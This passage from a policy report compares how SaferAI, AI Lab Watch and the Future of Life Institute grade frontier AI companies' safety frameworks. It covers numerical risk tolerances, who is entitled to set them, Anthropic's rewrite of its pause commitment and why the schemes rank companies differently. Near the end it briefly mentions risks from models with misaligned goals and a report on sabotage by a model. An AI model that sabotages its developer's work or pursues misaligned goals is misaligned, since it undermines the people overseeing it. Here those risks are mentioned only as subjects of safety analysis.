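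However, the Code lets companies define these tiers by model capabilities, and estimates of risk are optional. Harrow could therefore define a tier as models that score 60% on its hacking test, without stating the chance of a $500 million attack. It would comply if it justified the choice and kept a margin, though the AI Office could still question its reasons for choosing 60%.

METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a sample document for a hypothetical developer, shows how the Code could change what companies write. METR based it mainly on the Code and gave risk acceptance its own heading, separate from risk analysis. If a company copied this structure, a missing limit would at least be obvious.

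It is unclear whether any framework published in 2026 states a probability and a severity together. Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek have all published frameworks newer than the versions that Stelling and colleagues marked. xAI's framework of 30 June (xAI, 2026) uses the Code's terminology and describes the company's understanding of various risk scenarios, but a company can adopt the Code's terms without adopting a numerical limit. The Future of Life Institute's panel found that thresholds are rarely quantitative, but it did so before xAI published this framework.

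### Can anyone estimate the probability?

The main objection to numerical tolerances is that nobody can tell whether a company meets them. To be 95% confident from experience alone that an event happens less than once in 10,000 years, an observer would need about 30,000 years without one. Even a hundred nuclear plants together would take 300 years to provide that evidence.

Nuclear engineers get around this by combining the failure rates of parts, such as pumps and valves, for which they have long records. AI developers can break a risk into steps in the same way, but they have less data on each step, and many of the steps depend on people, including criminals who look for ways around the safeguards.

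Cohere uses a version of this objection to exclude nuclear and radiological risks, as well as models that replicate themselves, because it considers research on the likelihood of such harms immature. Anthropic likewise left highly persuasive models out of its commitments in March 2025 because it thought the capability was not well enough understood. Collman and colleagues reply that a well-supported claim that a risk is below some percentage would justify leaving it out, but that a lack of understanding does not. They are right, because a company that knows little about a risk can't know that it is small.

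The objection also applies less to stating a tolerance than to proving that a company meets it. Harrow can decide today that it will accept at most a 1% chance of a $500 million attack, because that is a judgement about values and requires no forecast. It needs the forecast only to show that its model stays below 1%. Campos and colleagues add that companies without a stated tolerance still have an implicit one, because they decide which safeguards are enough. If a company refuses to give a number, outsiders can't see that decision.

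Another worry is false precision, since Harrow's figure of 0.76% rests on guesses. If a release depended on that figure, Harrow's managers would have an incentive to find experts whose guesses kept it low. A tolerance could then make a decision look rigorous when the company had made it for commercial reasons.

Microsoft prefers qualitative capability thresholds because they allow flexibility while the understanding of AI risk is still developing. SaferAI's scorers reply that a company can revise a number too, and that a vague threshold may be more arbitrary than a cautious estimate. These arguments are about thresholds on tests, but they apply at least as well to risk tolerances. Readers would notice if Harrow raised its limit from 1% to 2%, but they could easily miss a reinterpretation of "acceptable" because the wording would stay the same.

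Collman and colleagues want the framework to specify a process for estimating risks, known and unknown, before and after safeguards. They don't insist that the numbers appear in the framework, since a company may need to update them often. They also predict that honest estimates would make continued development look reckless, which would give companies a strong reason not to publish any. This prediction rests on their view that superintelligence would most likely end in disaster.

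Harrow could deal with much of the uncertainty by stating how confident it must be that the risk is below its 1% limit. Suppose its experts think the residual risk is probably about 0.76% but could be anywhere from 0.2% to 4%. If Harrow goes by the best guess, it may release the model. If it has promised to be 95% sure that the risk is below 1%, and 4% is the upper end of the experts' 95% range, it must first cut the risk to about a quarter of its current level or gather evidence that narrows the range. Under the second rule, uncertainty can delay a release, so Harrow has a reason to find out how often a successful attack does that much damage.

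## Who may decide what risk is acceptable, and do the schemes ask?

Harrow's managers chose to accept a 1% chance each year of a $500 million cyberattack. They and their shareholders would profit from releasing the model, but most of the losses from an attack would fall on other companies and their customers, who never agreed to the risk. Such a decision has process legitimacy if the people who made it were entitled to, and if those affected can accept how it was made. The graders' legitimacy is also open to question, since nobody elected SaferAI or the Future of Life Institute to judge AI companies.

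### Regulators in principle, companies in practice

Campos and colleagues define risk tolerance as the level of risk that society, rather than the company, is willing to accept. They think regulators should set it through "democratically legitimate processes". CFG, a European think tank, finds that government agencies commonly define acceptable risk in the nuclear, food, pharmaceutical and aviation industries.

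Alaga and colleagues point out that each AI developer decides for itself what "acceptable" means, because there is no universal standard. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) criticises AI technologists for trying to set risk tolerances themselves when democratic deliberation should settle them. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes a similar case, arguing that the appetite for risk varies greatly between industries, institutions and countries. It cites a survey in which 51–78% of AI experts agreed that third parties should set the thresholds for intolerable risk. But a third party could be a standards body or another group of experts, so the survey supports taking the decision away from companies more than it supports giving it to the public.

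Until regulators set a tolerance, Campos and colleagues want companies to consult the public and seek guidance from whatever regulators exist.

### Less than one point out of 100

SaferAI has a criterion for this consultation. It makes up half of the marks for the process of setting a tolerance, which is 20% of the marks for risk tolerance, which is 35% of one of the four dimensions. Its share of the total is therefore

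0.25 × 0.35 × 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.00875,

or 0.875 points out of 100. A company can earn more than that, 1.25 points, by specifying how often it tests its models.

Almost no company has earned any part of this point. All five companies on the Future of Life Institute's July 2025 score sheet got zero. In the later assessment by Stelling and colleagues, Google DeepMind got 10% because its framework mentions "relevant high-quality research" and information shared through industry forums. Neither is a consultation with the public or a regulator, so the 10% seems generous.

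The criterion is also easy to meet. A company can either consult the public or seek a regulator's guidance, so Harrow could probably get full marks without asking any member of the public. It could also keep the 1% after a public consultation in which nearly everyone said it was too high.

The rubric by Alaga and colleagues has no criterion for consultation or consent. Its closest indicator is expert review. An expert might show Harrow that its filters stop eight in ten criminal groups rather than nine in ten, but expertise doesn't give anyone the right to accept the remaining risk on behalf of strangers. Alaga and colleagues write that companies should not "grade their own homework", and that governments should ultimately judge whether a framework is adequate, with input from academia and civil society. But this principle is about who grades the framework, so graders can't use it to mark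 down a company that consulted nobody.

None of the 37 indicators in the Future of Life Institute's index is specifically about consultation either.

### Participation, procedure and results

The political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished two sources of legitimacy, people's participation ("input") and good results ("output"). Vivien Schmidt later added a third, the fairness of the procedure in between ("throughput").

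| Source of legitimacy | Question about Harrow's 1% | Closest match in the three schemes |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | Did the people who bear the risk have a say? | SaferAI's criterion on consultation |
| Fair procedure | Were the people who decided impartial, open about their reasons and answerable to someone? | The rubric's indicators for rationales and oversight, SaferAI's governance criteria, the index's governance domain |
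| Good results | Does the limit protect people well enough? | The rubric's effectiveness category |

Aviation shows that a risk limit can be legitimate even when the public has little direct part in setting it. Few passengers have heard of the rule that allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. They can accept it because the agency that set it answers to an elected government, and because flying is very safe.

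Harrow can't rely on either of these, because its managers answer to shareholders and nobody can yet observe whether its framework prevents catastrophes. Consultation therefore matters more for an AI company than for an aviation regulator, at least until a public body takes over the decision.

Whom the company consults matters too. Calder could survey its paying customers and find that most accept a 10% risk, but people who have never used its model would share that risk without the model's benefits. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, found a similar mismatch. The experts judged AI users and other affected people to be the most vulnerable to AI risks, but considered developers, governments, regulators and standards bodies the most responsible for addressing those risks.

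### Should legitimacy be a dimension of its own?

The main argument against grading legitimacy is that a framework can be legitimate or safe without being both. A government could protect the public well by imposing a very strict framework on Harrow without asking anyone. Calder could win a referendum on a framework that fails to stop a pandemic. If a grader averaged legitimacy with the other dimensions, Calder's popularity would offset its weak safeguards in the overall score.

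Companies could also easily hold a consultation just for show, since they would choose the participants, the questions and the background material. Even a sincere company would have trouble consulting people well. Ziosi and colleagues find that methods for systematically involving affected people are limited or underused, and they list turning such involvement into concrete risk management as an open problem. No company could consult everyone affected by risks that cross borders.

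The argument for asking who decides rests on the word "acceptable". A patient may accept a 1% chance of dying in an operation, but the surgeon can't accept it for her, however good the odds. Likewise, a framework that keeps risk "acceptable" must keep it at a level that someone was entitled to accept. Alaga and colleagues define effectiveness as keeping risk to an acceptable level, so a grader who never asks who accepted that level has applied only part of the definition. If the company decides what is acceptable, it can make an ineffective framework count as effective by raising its own risk tolerance.

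This argument is convincing, but a grader can accept it without averaging legitimacy into an overall score. The grader could instead report two findings side by side: how much risk the framework would leave, and who accepted that much risk and how. For Harrow, the entry might be "0.76% a year, against a limit of 1% that management set without consultation". A reader could then see that Harrow meets its own limit and that nobody outside the company agreed to it. If a regulator later set the limit at 0.5%, the risk estimate would stay the same, but Harrow would no longer pass.

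### What risk does the public accept?

The most direct evidence comes from a survey of 933 Australians, reported in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026). Of those surveyed, 94% expect AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. Half wouldn't accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in return for solving climate change and living 20 years longer. To cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, 80% would support delaying advanced AI by ten years, and a majority would support a 50-year delay.

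These answers don't translate directly into a risk tolerance. "As safe as aviation" could mean the risk per flight, which Noetel puts at one death in 30 million, or the total of about 150 deaths a year. If respondents meant an average of 150 deaths a year, a catastrophe that killed a million people could have a yearly chance of at most 150 ÷ 1,000,000, or 0.015%. Few respondents would have had a figure like that in mind. Noetel, who helped run the survey, also uses it to argue for stricter regulation.

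The even split over the 1% risk may be the most useful result. If half the public refuses a risk that many others would take, no limit can have everyone's consent, and a fair procedure has to settle the disagreement.

The experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* thought the actual risks were well above 1%. They estimated that, if current trends continue, 18 of 24 types of risk each have at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years. But their examples of catastrophe include a loss of more than $100 billion, which is much milder than what many survey respondents probably imagine.

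American polls show a demand for outside control but don't establish how much risk people would accept:

- In September 2026, 86% of respondents supported independent safety standards for AI companies and 73% were concerned about a threat to human survival, according to the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).
- Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026).
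- Likely voters preferred mandatory safety standards to every alternative they were offered in the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a poll by a group that works on AI policy.
- Americans have little confidence in either main party to manage AI, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026).

Many Americans don't trust either political party on this subject, which complicates the case for regulators because an agency gets much of its legitimacy from the elected politicians it answers to. They may still trust politicians more than they trust the companies. In Australia, only 23% of people trust technology companies to ensure that AI is safe.

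Unlike a survey, which records people's first reactions, a citizens' assembly gives them time to learn and argue. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes one held in French-speaking Switzerland in November 2025. The organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly selected addresses, got 734 replies to a questionnaire, and chose 40 volunteers to reflect the population. In the questionnaire, 31% wanted the Swiss government to have main responsibility for governing AI, 17% preferred independent oversight bodies, 6% preferred the technology companies, and 27% didn't know. After four days, the 40 citizens made 20 proposals, including a federal AI office and labels for work made by humans. The report's summary of the proposals includes no limit on catastrophic risk.

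No assembly appears to have set such a limit yet, although the task may suit one well. Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, argues that assemblies are good at deciding how much risk a society will bear to pursue its goals, and at reviewing afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately. They are badly suited to diagnosing a technical incident, which takes speed and specialist knowledge. An assembly could, for example, hear what Harrow's model is good for, what an attack would do, and how likely experts think one is, with estimates from 0.2% to 4%. It could then choose a limit and decide how sure Harrow must be of staying below it, and engineers would work out the test scores and filters.

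A Swiss assembly could not represent people in Kenya or Brazil who would share the risk. Connected by Data's *Global Citizen Deliberation on Artificial Intelligence* describes five ways to involve citizens internationally, including an independent global assembly and a series of local dialogues around the world. None of the five would bind a company unless a government adopted the result.

### The graders' own standing

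Graders need less authority than the people who set the limit on acceptable risk, because anyone may criticise a safety framework and a company can ignore the criticism. But Alaga and colleagues expect grades to change companies' behaviour mainly when people see the grading as legitimate, so graders have good reason to show that they are competent, open and independent.

The Future of Life Institute chose the seven members of its panel for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. Most are academics, but one, Sneha Revanur, leads Encode, an organisation that campaigns for AI regulation. Another is Stuart Russell, whose limit on the risk of losing control of AI is one in a hundred million. Strict views like these probably lower every company's grade more than they change the ranking. The institute also chose the indicators, one of which gives companies credit for answering the institute's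 survey.

In that survey, the institute asks companies whether they have financial, governance or commercial ties to their outside testers. Graders should answer the same questions about themselves. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the institute, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Anthropic got the highest grade. Elon Musk, who later founded xAI, gave the institute $10 million in 2015, and xAI got an F. The panel does the grading, so these ties don't show that the grades are biased, but readers should know about them.

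SaferAI has a more direct conflict of interest, because it helped write the G42 framework that it then ranked third. In two one-sentence footnotes, Stelling and colleagues disclose this help without saying who did the work or whether G42 paid for it. When they describe the scoring process, they don't mention anyone stepping aside for G42. Financial auditors call this a self-review threat, because people tend to be lenient about work they contributed to.

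Even slight leniency towards G42 could have affected the ranking. G42 scored 24% and Meta, in fourth place, scored 21%, so the two would have tied without an eighth of G42's points. The conflict of interest also affects the peer ceiling, which Stelling and colleagues present as what the industry has shown to be achievable. Some of the highest marks used to set the ceiling are G42's, so it may partly reflect what SaferAI could persuade one company to write.

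SaferAI staff also wrote most of the paper behind the criteria, and the Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's structure for its Safety Frameworks domain. If both organisations find the same gap in a framework, their agreement is weaker evidence that the gap matters than two independent opinions would be.

Ziosi and colleagues collect several proposals for making outside assessors more independent, such as public declarations of conflicts, pooled funding, and a list of auditors that a regulator assigns in rotation. They also warn that only a few well-resourced organisations can do rigorous evaluations, which makes it hard to exclude everyone with a tie to a company. For G42's framework, a simpler remedy is available: someone with no connection to G42 or SaferAI could score it again and check the result against SaferAI's published reasons, which would show whether SaferAI was lenient.

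## What does each scheme see when a company rewrites its framework?

Anthropic's framework had SaferAI's highest score when the company rewrote it in February 2026. The rewrite dropped the framework's best-known promise, which was to pause if Anthropic could not put adequate safeguards in place. Comparing the two versions shows how well each scheme detects a change this large.

### The promise before and after

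In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic publicly promised not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. If a model needed stronger safeguards that were not ready, the company would first look for interim measures that gave the same assurance. If it found none, it would withdraw a released model, or delete the weights of a model it could not secure. It would also pause training any model at least as capable until its security was good enough.

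Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) lists what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors separately from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For a model that could dramatically speed up AI research, for example, the industry list includes security strong enough to stop well-resourced attackers from stealing the weights. Anthropic's own list includes ambitious research projects on security, detailed logs of its AI development, and public reports on the results. The company says it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations unilaterally. But it lowered none of its existing safeguards, as Williams and Freund point out, and it promises to maintain or improve its protections against chemical and biological weapons.

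Anthropic attributes the change mainly to a collective action problem. If one careful developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this situation has not yet arisen. Williams and Freund report another reason. The old policy gave the company an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a high threshold, because doing so would have triggered very costly safeguards or a pause.

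To compensate, Anthropic added two kinds of document. Every three to six months, it will publish a Risk Report that assesses the overall risk from its models and explains why it is going ahead. It will also keep a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of nonbinding safety goals.

### Who has to prove what about competitors

The old promise was never unconditional. A footnote in version 2.2 allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if a competitor was about to cross a threshold without equivalent ones. Version 3.0 has clauses about competitors too, but they work the other way round:

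| What Anthropic knows about its competitors | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| One has, or will soon have, an equally dangerous model without equivalent safeguards | May lower its own required safeguards | No duty to delay |
| The evidence is unclear | Must have the required safeguards first | No duty to delay |
| Strong evidence that none will soon catch up, or that all who might have strong safeguards | Must have the required safeguards first | Must delay if needed, but only for "highly capable" models |

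A "highly capable" model is one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year. For such models, the two versions differ most when the evidence is unclear, and Anthropic expects to lack the information it needs "in many cases". Under the old version, Anthropic needed a reason to lower its safeguards, whereas under the new one it has to raise them only if it has evidence about its competitors.

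Anthropic has since softened this a little. In April 2026 it clarified that it remains free to pause in any circumstances. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, adds that the company "would strongly consider pausing" even when none of the clauses applies, which is much weaker than a promise to pause.

### Seven grades for one rewrite

Graders using the rubric by Alaga and colleagues would probably move six of the seven grades, in different directions. The table gives one reading of version 3.0 against version 2.2:

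| Criterion | What changed | Likely effect on the grade |
|---|---|---|
| Credibility | No general promise to hold back a model that lacks adequate safeguards | Lower |
| Robustness | Stronger safeguards for future models are now mostly recommendations | Lower |
| Feasibility | The remaining promises are ones Anthropic expects to keep alone | Higher |
| Compliance | The board and a separate oversight trust must approve a Risk Report if comparisons with competitors play a major role in the decision to go ahead | Slightly higher |
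| Empowerment | Little | None |
| Transparency | Regular reports on overall risk, with reasons for going ahead | Higher |
| External scrutiny | Public outside reviews, though Anthropic must hold them only in narrow cases | Slightly higher |

Four grades rise and two fall, and both that fall concern effectiveness. Averaging the grades could therefore suggest that the framework had improved, which would mislead a reader who mainly wants to know whether the rules would keep a dangerous model off the market.

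Credibility should fall only modestly, because Anthropic could have fully complied with version 2.2 and still lowered its safeguards once a reckless competitor appeared. Anthropic never had a policy that promised unconditionally to pause, so a grader who compared version 3.0 with such a promise would overstate the fall.

### A loss of about 1.6 points

SaferAI has a criterion for the rule on halting development. The analysis dimension makes up 25% of the total score, turning a risk tolerance into working thresholds makes up 65% of that dimension, and the halting rule makes up 20% of that part:

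0.25 × 0.65 × 0.20 = 0.0325, or 3.25 points out of 100.

Version 2.2 earned 50% on this criterion, which contributed about 1.6 percentage points to Anthropic's total of 34%. Stelling and colleagues have not scored version 3.0, which came out after their assessment period. A score of zero on this criterion would lower Anthropic's total to about 32%, just behind OpenAI. The actual drop would probably be smaller, because Anthropic still promises to delay in some circumstances. A score of 25% would lower the total by 0.8 points, and a score of 10% would lower it by 1.3.

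Less well-known changes could affect the score about as much. Version 3.0 no longer uses computing power to set the interval between tests, so it would probably lose some of the 1.25 points that version 2.2 earned for its testing schedule. Anthropic also dropped its promise to notify the US government when a model needs more than the basic level of protection. That promise had helped it score 90% for sharing information.

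Version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework would gain marks elsewhere. None of the twelve companies had promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference, so they all scored 0% on that criterion. Anthropic now says that outside reviewers of its Risk Reports may publish what they like, including concerns about the company's conduct, apart from confidential information.

Anthropic's total might therefore change by only a point or two. Readers would learn more from the mark for the halting rule than from the total, but they would have to know to look for it among 65 criteria.

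### The top grade, and a rebuke

According to the Future of Life Institute, reviewers for the summer 2026 index complained of a "moving goalpost" and argued that the retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Anthropic still got a B- for its framework, the highest grade in that domain.

One explanation is that its competitors weakened their commitments too, so it kept its lead. The institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally, and that some companies cited competitors' conduct. But reviewers are supposed to grade against absolute standards, so if all four companies weakened their commitments, all four grades should fall. Outsiders can't tell whether they did, because the individual grades are confidential and the panel had other new evidence to consider, such as Anthropic's separate compliance framework.

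The retreat may have kept Anthropic from a better overall grade, since the company missed a B- by only 0.04. If reviewers took off a quarter of a letter grade in this domain because of the pause, that deduction alone lowered the overall score by 0.04. The published grade is a C+, the same as in the previous edition.

The institute's written advice is more informative than its grades. The institute tells Anthropic to reverse the "walk-back on pause commitments" and gives Google DeepMind similar advice, but its main recommendations for OpenAI and Meta don't mention pausing. It also reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development in 2026, and that Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. All three did so on the condition that well-resourced competitors in several countries stop at the same time, under terms that everyone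 can verify, and no company offered to go first.

### Looser wording at Google DeepMind and xAI

Stelling and colleagues compared two other frameworks before and after a revision. Google DeepMind's version 3.0 is vaguer than version 2.0 in several places:

| Subject | Version 2.0 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous acceleration of AI research | A substantial speed-up from 2020–2024 rates, such as a doubling | A substantial speed-up from "historical rates" |
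| Cyberattacks | Two thresholds with numerical benchmarks | One shared definition |
| The company's case that a model is safe | "Will be updated" through further testing and new threat models | "May be updated if deemed necessary" |
| Oversight | Three named councils | An "appropriate governance function" |
| Competitors | No provision | The company may use a model's marginal risk to justify deploying it |

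Stelling and colleagues lowered several of Google DeepMind's marks in response, including those for its thresholds and for monitoring whether its safeguards work. Its mark for monitoring is still the highest of any company, at 75%. To support that mark, they quote the sentence containing "may be updated if deemed necessary", which they list elsewhere as a weakening. A reader who saw only the 75% would think monitoring was one of the company's strengths.

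Google DeepMind also extended its framework to cover manipulation, misalignment and internal use of models, which the Future of Life Institute counts as progress. But a framework can cover more risks while committing the company to less on each, and a single grade for the new version would combine these two changes.

xAI's changes between February and August 2025 are harder to defend. The February draft committed the company to having outsiders test its safeguards, but the August version says only that xAI may give outside testers unredacted versions of its publications. A promise to notify law enforcement immediately became a statement that xAI "may notify" them. xAI also removed specific capability thresholds from the draft, and Grok 4, which it had released in July, had already exceeded the ones for cyberattacks, as Stelling and colleagues note. The February document was only a draft,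 and the thresholds may have been badly chosen, but deleting a limit just after exceeding it looks much more like weakening than learning.

SaferAI's marks registered the weaker promises on testing and notification, though xAI's much larger fall in risk tolerance came mostly from stricter scoring.

### Learning or weakening?

The rubric has an indicator under robustness that rewards a company for updating its framework as it learns, since one that never revised it would be stuck with its first mistakes. A grader must therefore know whether the company learned something before giving credit. The scores from SaferAI show whether the new text meets SaferAI's criteria better or worse than the old text, but not why the company changed it.

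In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened the interval between its comprehensive tests from three months to six. It admitted on its policy updates page that it had finished its latest round three days late, and said the shorter interval had led to rushed work. That reason is plausible, although a careless company would also relax a deadline after missing it. SaferAI later gave the six-month interval 100%, so the change could not have lowered Anthropic's score for it.

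The timing of a framework change is useful evidence. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its next security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders stealing a model. Anthropic explained that the main danger was many people using a model without its filters, and that this was more likely to result from a trick that defeats the filters than from theft. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic made the change in the same month it first activated the standard, when meeting it had become an immediate and expensive problem.

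On 10 February 2026, Anthropic wrote that its newest model had not crossed the threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher, but that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Crossing the threshold would have obliged the company to make a case that it had reduced the risks from models with misaligned goals to acceptable levels. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its framework removed both the threshold and the obligation, so Anthropic no longer promised to show that these risks were acceptably low. It did continue to analyse them, since it had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by that model and the new Risk Reports cover similar ground.

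Version 3.0 therefore seems both to reflect learning and to weaken the framework. A company could hardly discover how a pause rule distorts its own judgements without trying one, so that reason is a real lesson. The collective action problem was not new in 2026, since Anthropic had already written an escape clause for it. A change based on a real lesson can still leave the public with less protection, so a grader should record the reason for a change separately from its effect on risk.

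### What a change log would add

Stelling and colleagues recommend change logs that give the reasons for each revision, and cite Anthropic's version 3.0 as evidence that companies can explain their changes. Anthropic published its reasoning at length, but in a separate post. The log inside the policy has only two sentences on the change, which call it a "comprehensive rewrite" and link to the post. Anthropic offers marked-up comparisons for versions 3.1 to 3.3 but lists none for 3.0, where readers needed one most. Version 2.2 had committed the company to recording "any differences from the prior draft" in a change log, and two sentences and a link hardly do that. To find out whether the policy still included the promise to notify the US government, a reader would have had to compare the documents line by line.

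Anthropic's later change logs are better. In the entry for version 3.4, Anthropic says that it will share fully unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance, because some of the information is too sensitive to circulate so widely in a growing company. The change matters because Anthropic had relied on employees to object if the public version left out too much. Readers can see the old rule, the new one and the reason for the change, so they can disagree with it if they find the reason weak.

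In May 2026 Anthropic rewrote its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". Under the old wording, a model had to give significant help with a weapon that could do far more damage than COVID-19. Now the damage need only be comparable to COVID-19, but the model must be able to stand in for a world-leading specialist. The first change makes the threshold easier to reach and the second probably makes it harder. The log entry for the rewrite may be accurate, but it leaves out the most important fact, which is whether the threshold is now easier or harder to reach overall.

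A written justification, such as the one California requires for material changes, is less useful than an estimate of what the change does to the risk, which requires a risk tolerance to compare it with. Suppose that Harrow lowers its requirement for filters, so that they need to stop only eight criminal groups in ten instead of nine, and explains that the old filters blocked too many honest customers. The residual risk would rise from 0.76% to

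0.9 × 0.8% + 0.1 × 4% = 1.12% a year.

That is above Harrow's limit of 1%, however good the explanation is. Harrow would have to either improve its security to compensate or publicly raise the limit.

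## Why do the schemes rank the same companies differently?

SaferAI puts Meta just ahead of Google DeepMind, but AI Lab Watch and the Future of Life Institute's index both put Google DeepMind well ahead. The table gives the scores of the five companies that all three have graded, with each company's rank among the five.

| Company | SaferAI, 2025 | AI Lab Watch, July 2025 | Index, December 2025 | Index, July 2026 |
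|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% (1st) | 27% (1st) | 2.67 (1st) | 2.66 (1st) |
| OpenAI | 33% (2nd) | 17% (3rd) | 2.31 (2nd) | 2.28 (2nd) |
| Meta | 21% (3rd) | 5% (4th) | 1.10 (5th) | 1.32 (4th) |
| Google DeepMind | 20% (4th) | 21% (2nd) | 2.08 (3rd) | 2.01 (3rd) |
| xAI | 16% (5th) | 3% (5th) | 1.17 (4th) | 0.65 (5th) |

Stelling and colleagues attribute this reversal to what each scheme covers. They score only the commitments in a framework, whereas the other two schemes also count things like safety research and reports on individual models. Meta commits more explicitly to modelling risks and monitoring models after release, while Google DeepMind hedges more. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the assessments complement each other rather than conflict. Differences in coverage explain the gap in AI Lab Watch well, but they don't fully explain the gap in the index.

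### Coverage, measurement and weight

Agencies that rate companies' environmental, social and governance performance also disagree. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six agencies' ratings of the same 924 firms and found an average correlation of 0.54 between two agencies, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Credit ratings from different agencies have a correlation of 0.99.

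They traced the disagreement to three causes:

- **Coverage**, which they call "scope": one agency counts lobbying and another ignores it.
- **Measurement**: two agencies both assess labour practices, but one looks at staff turnover and the other at court cases.
- **Weight**: two agencies both assess lobbying and labour practices, but one gives lobbying a larger share of the total.

To separate these causes, they sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 categories and estimated how much weight each agency gave each category. For any two agencies, coverage accounts for the differences that come from categories only one of them uses. Measurement accounts for the differences that would remain in the shared categories if both agencies used the same weights. The remaining differences are due to weight.

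On average, measurement accounted for 56% of the disagreement, coverage for 38% and weight for 6%. The shares varied a lot between pairs. Coverage explained 81% of the disagreement between KLD and MSCI, which belong to the same company, but 19% between Moody's and Refinitiv. When Berg and colleagues used another statistical method, coverage mattered as much as measurement. The small role of weight is therefore a firmer finding than the ranking of measurement above coverage.

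Nobody could calculate such shares for the AI schemes, because five companies are far too few to estimate dozens of weights. The AI schemes are also less independent, because the Future of Life Institute's scheme borrows from the other two, so teams working separately might disagree more.

The line between coverage and measurement is also hard to draw. Harrow gets credit from SaferAI for promising a trial, but in the index it gets credit for running one. This is a difference in measurement if "testing" is a single category, but a difference in coverage if promised tests and completed tests are separate categories. Berg and colleagues had the same difficulty. Measurement's share of the disagreement rose to 60% when they used a set of broader categories, but if they had compared only identical indicators, all the disagreement would have come from coverage.

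Sustainability ratings can be compared with outcomes outside the ratings. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) found that the scores contain real information despite the disagreement, especially about stock returns. AI safety has no comparable outcome, so agreement between two schemes doesn't show that either is right.

### Why Google DeepMind beats Meta elsewhere

Before rounding, Google DeepMind leads Meta by 16.4 points in AI Lab Watch. Two categories supply about 70% of that lead:

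- risk assessment: 0.27 × (29 − 1) = 7.6 points;
- safety research: 0.14 × (56 − 28) = 3.9 points.

Both concern what a company has done, which SaferAI doesn't score. Google DeepMind scores higher than Meta in all seven categories, so changing the weights would not put Meta ahead.

The index's Safety Frameworks domain is a better test of the coverage explanation because its indicators are SaferAI's four dimensions. If coverage fully explained the different rankings, Meta should have done at least as well as Google DeepMind in that domain. But in December 2025 the panel gave Google DeepMind a C+ and Meta a D+, according to the Future of Life Institute. That full-letter gap is about as large as the gap between their overall scores. Coverage may still explain some of the gap, since Google DeepMind had answered the institute's survey and Meta had not.

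Differences in measurement probably explain more of the disagreement. The panel called Meta's framework relatively comprehensive and the only one with thresholds based on outcomes, but it thought Meta had set the trigger for safeguards too high and left it unclear who decides. SaferAI's scorers gave Meta 50% and Google DeepMind 25% for describing their capability thresholds. They don't judge whether a threshold is too high, so Meta lost no points for that.

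The panel's general impression of each company may also have affected its grades. Berg and colleagues found that an agency that scored a firm well in one category tended to score it well in others, an effect that explained about 15% of the variation in category scores. They suggest this may be because analysts specialise in firms rather than topics. In both recent editions of the index, Google DeepMind got a better grade than Meta in all six domains, which could reflect either the panel's general impression or a real lead in every domain. Having different people grade each domain could help the institute distinguish between these explanations.

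Weight matters too, because Meta's lead over Google DeepMind in SaferAI's scheme is small. Meta scores higher on identification (23% to 22%), analysis (27% to 21%) and governance (15% to 11%), but lower on treatment (20% to 27%). Google DeepMind would lead if treatment counted for more than about 34% of the total instead of 25%, and the other three dimensions shared the rest equally. A panellist who cared most about safeguards could therefore accept all of SaferAI's marks and still prefer Google DeepMind. This is compatible with the 6% that Berg and colleagues found for weight, because a change that hardly affects the scores can still reverse the order of two companies that are nearly tied.

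Weighting also helps explain why AI Lab Watch ranks Google DeepMind above OpenAI. OpenAI does much better on sharing information about risk, but that category counts for only 8% of the overall score. If it counted for about 23%, and the other weights shrank in proportion, the two companies would tie.

### Averages and geometric means

Even with fixed marks and weights, the ranking can depend on how a grader combines the marks. SaferAI adds its four dimension scores and divides by four. A geometric mean multiplies them and takes the fourth root:

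geometric mean = (identification × analysis × treatment × governance)^(1/4)

If all four scores are equal, the two methods give the same result. The more uneven the scores are, the further the geometric mean falls below the average.

| Company | Four dimension scores | Average | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26, 21, 41, 49 | 34.3 | 32.4 |
| OpenAI | 32, 28, 38, 35 | 33.3 | 33.0 |
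| Meta | 23, 27, 20, 15 | 21.3 | 20.8 |
| Google DeepMind | 22, 21, 27, 11 | 20.3 | 19.2 |
| xAI | 22, 21, 5, 16 | 16.0 | 13.9 |
| NVIDIA | 14, 11, 14, 23 | 15.5 | 14.9 |

OpenAI overtakes Anthropic because OpenAI's scores are more even, and NVIDIA overtakes xAI because xAI scores only 5% for treatment. Meta stays ahead of Google DeepMind, so SaferAI's use of an average did not cause the schemes to rank those two in different orders.

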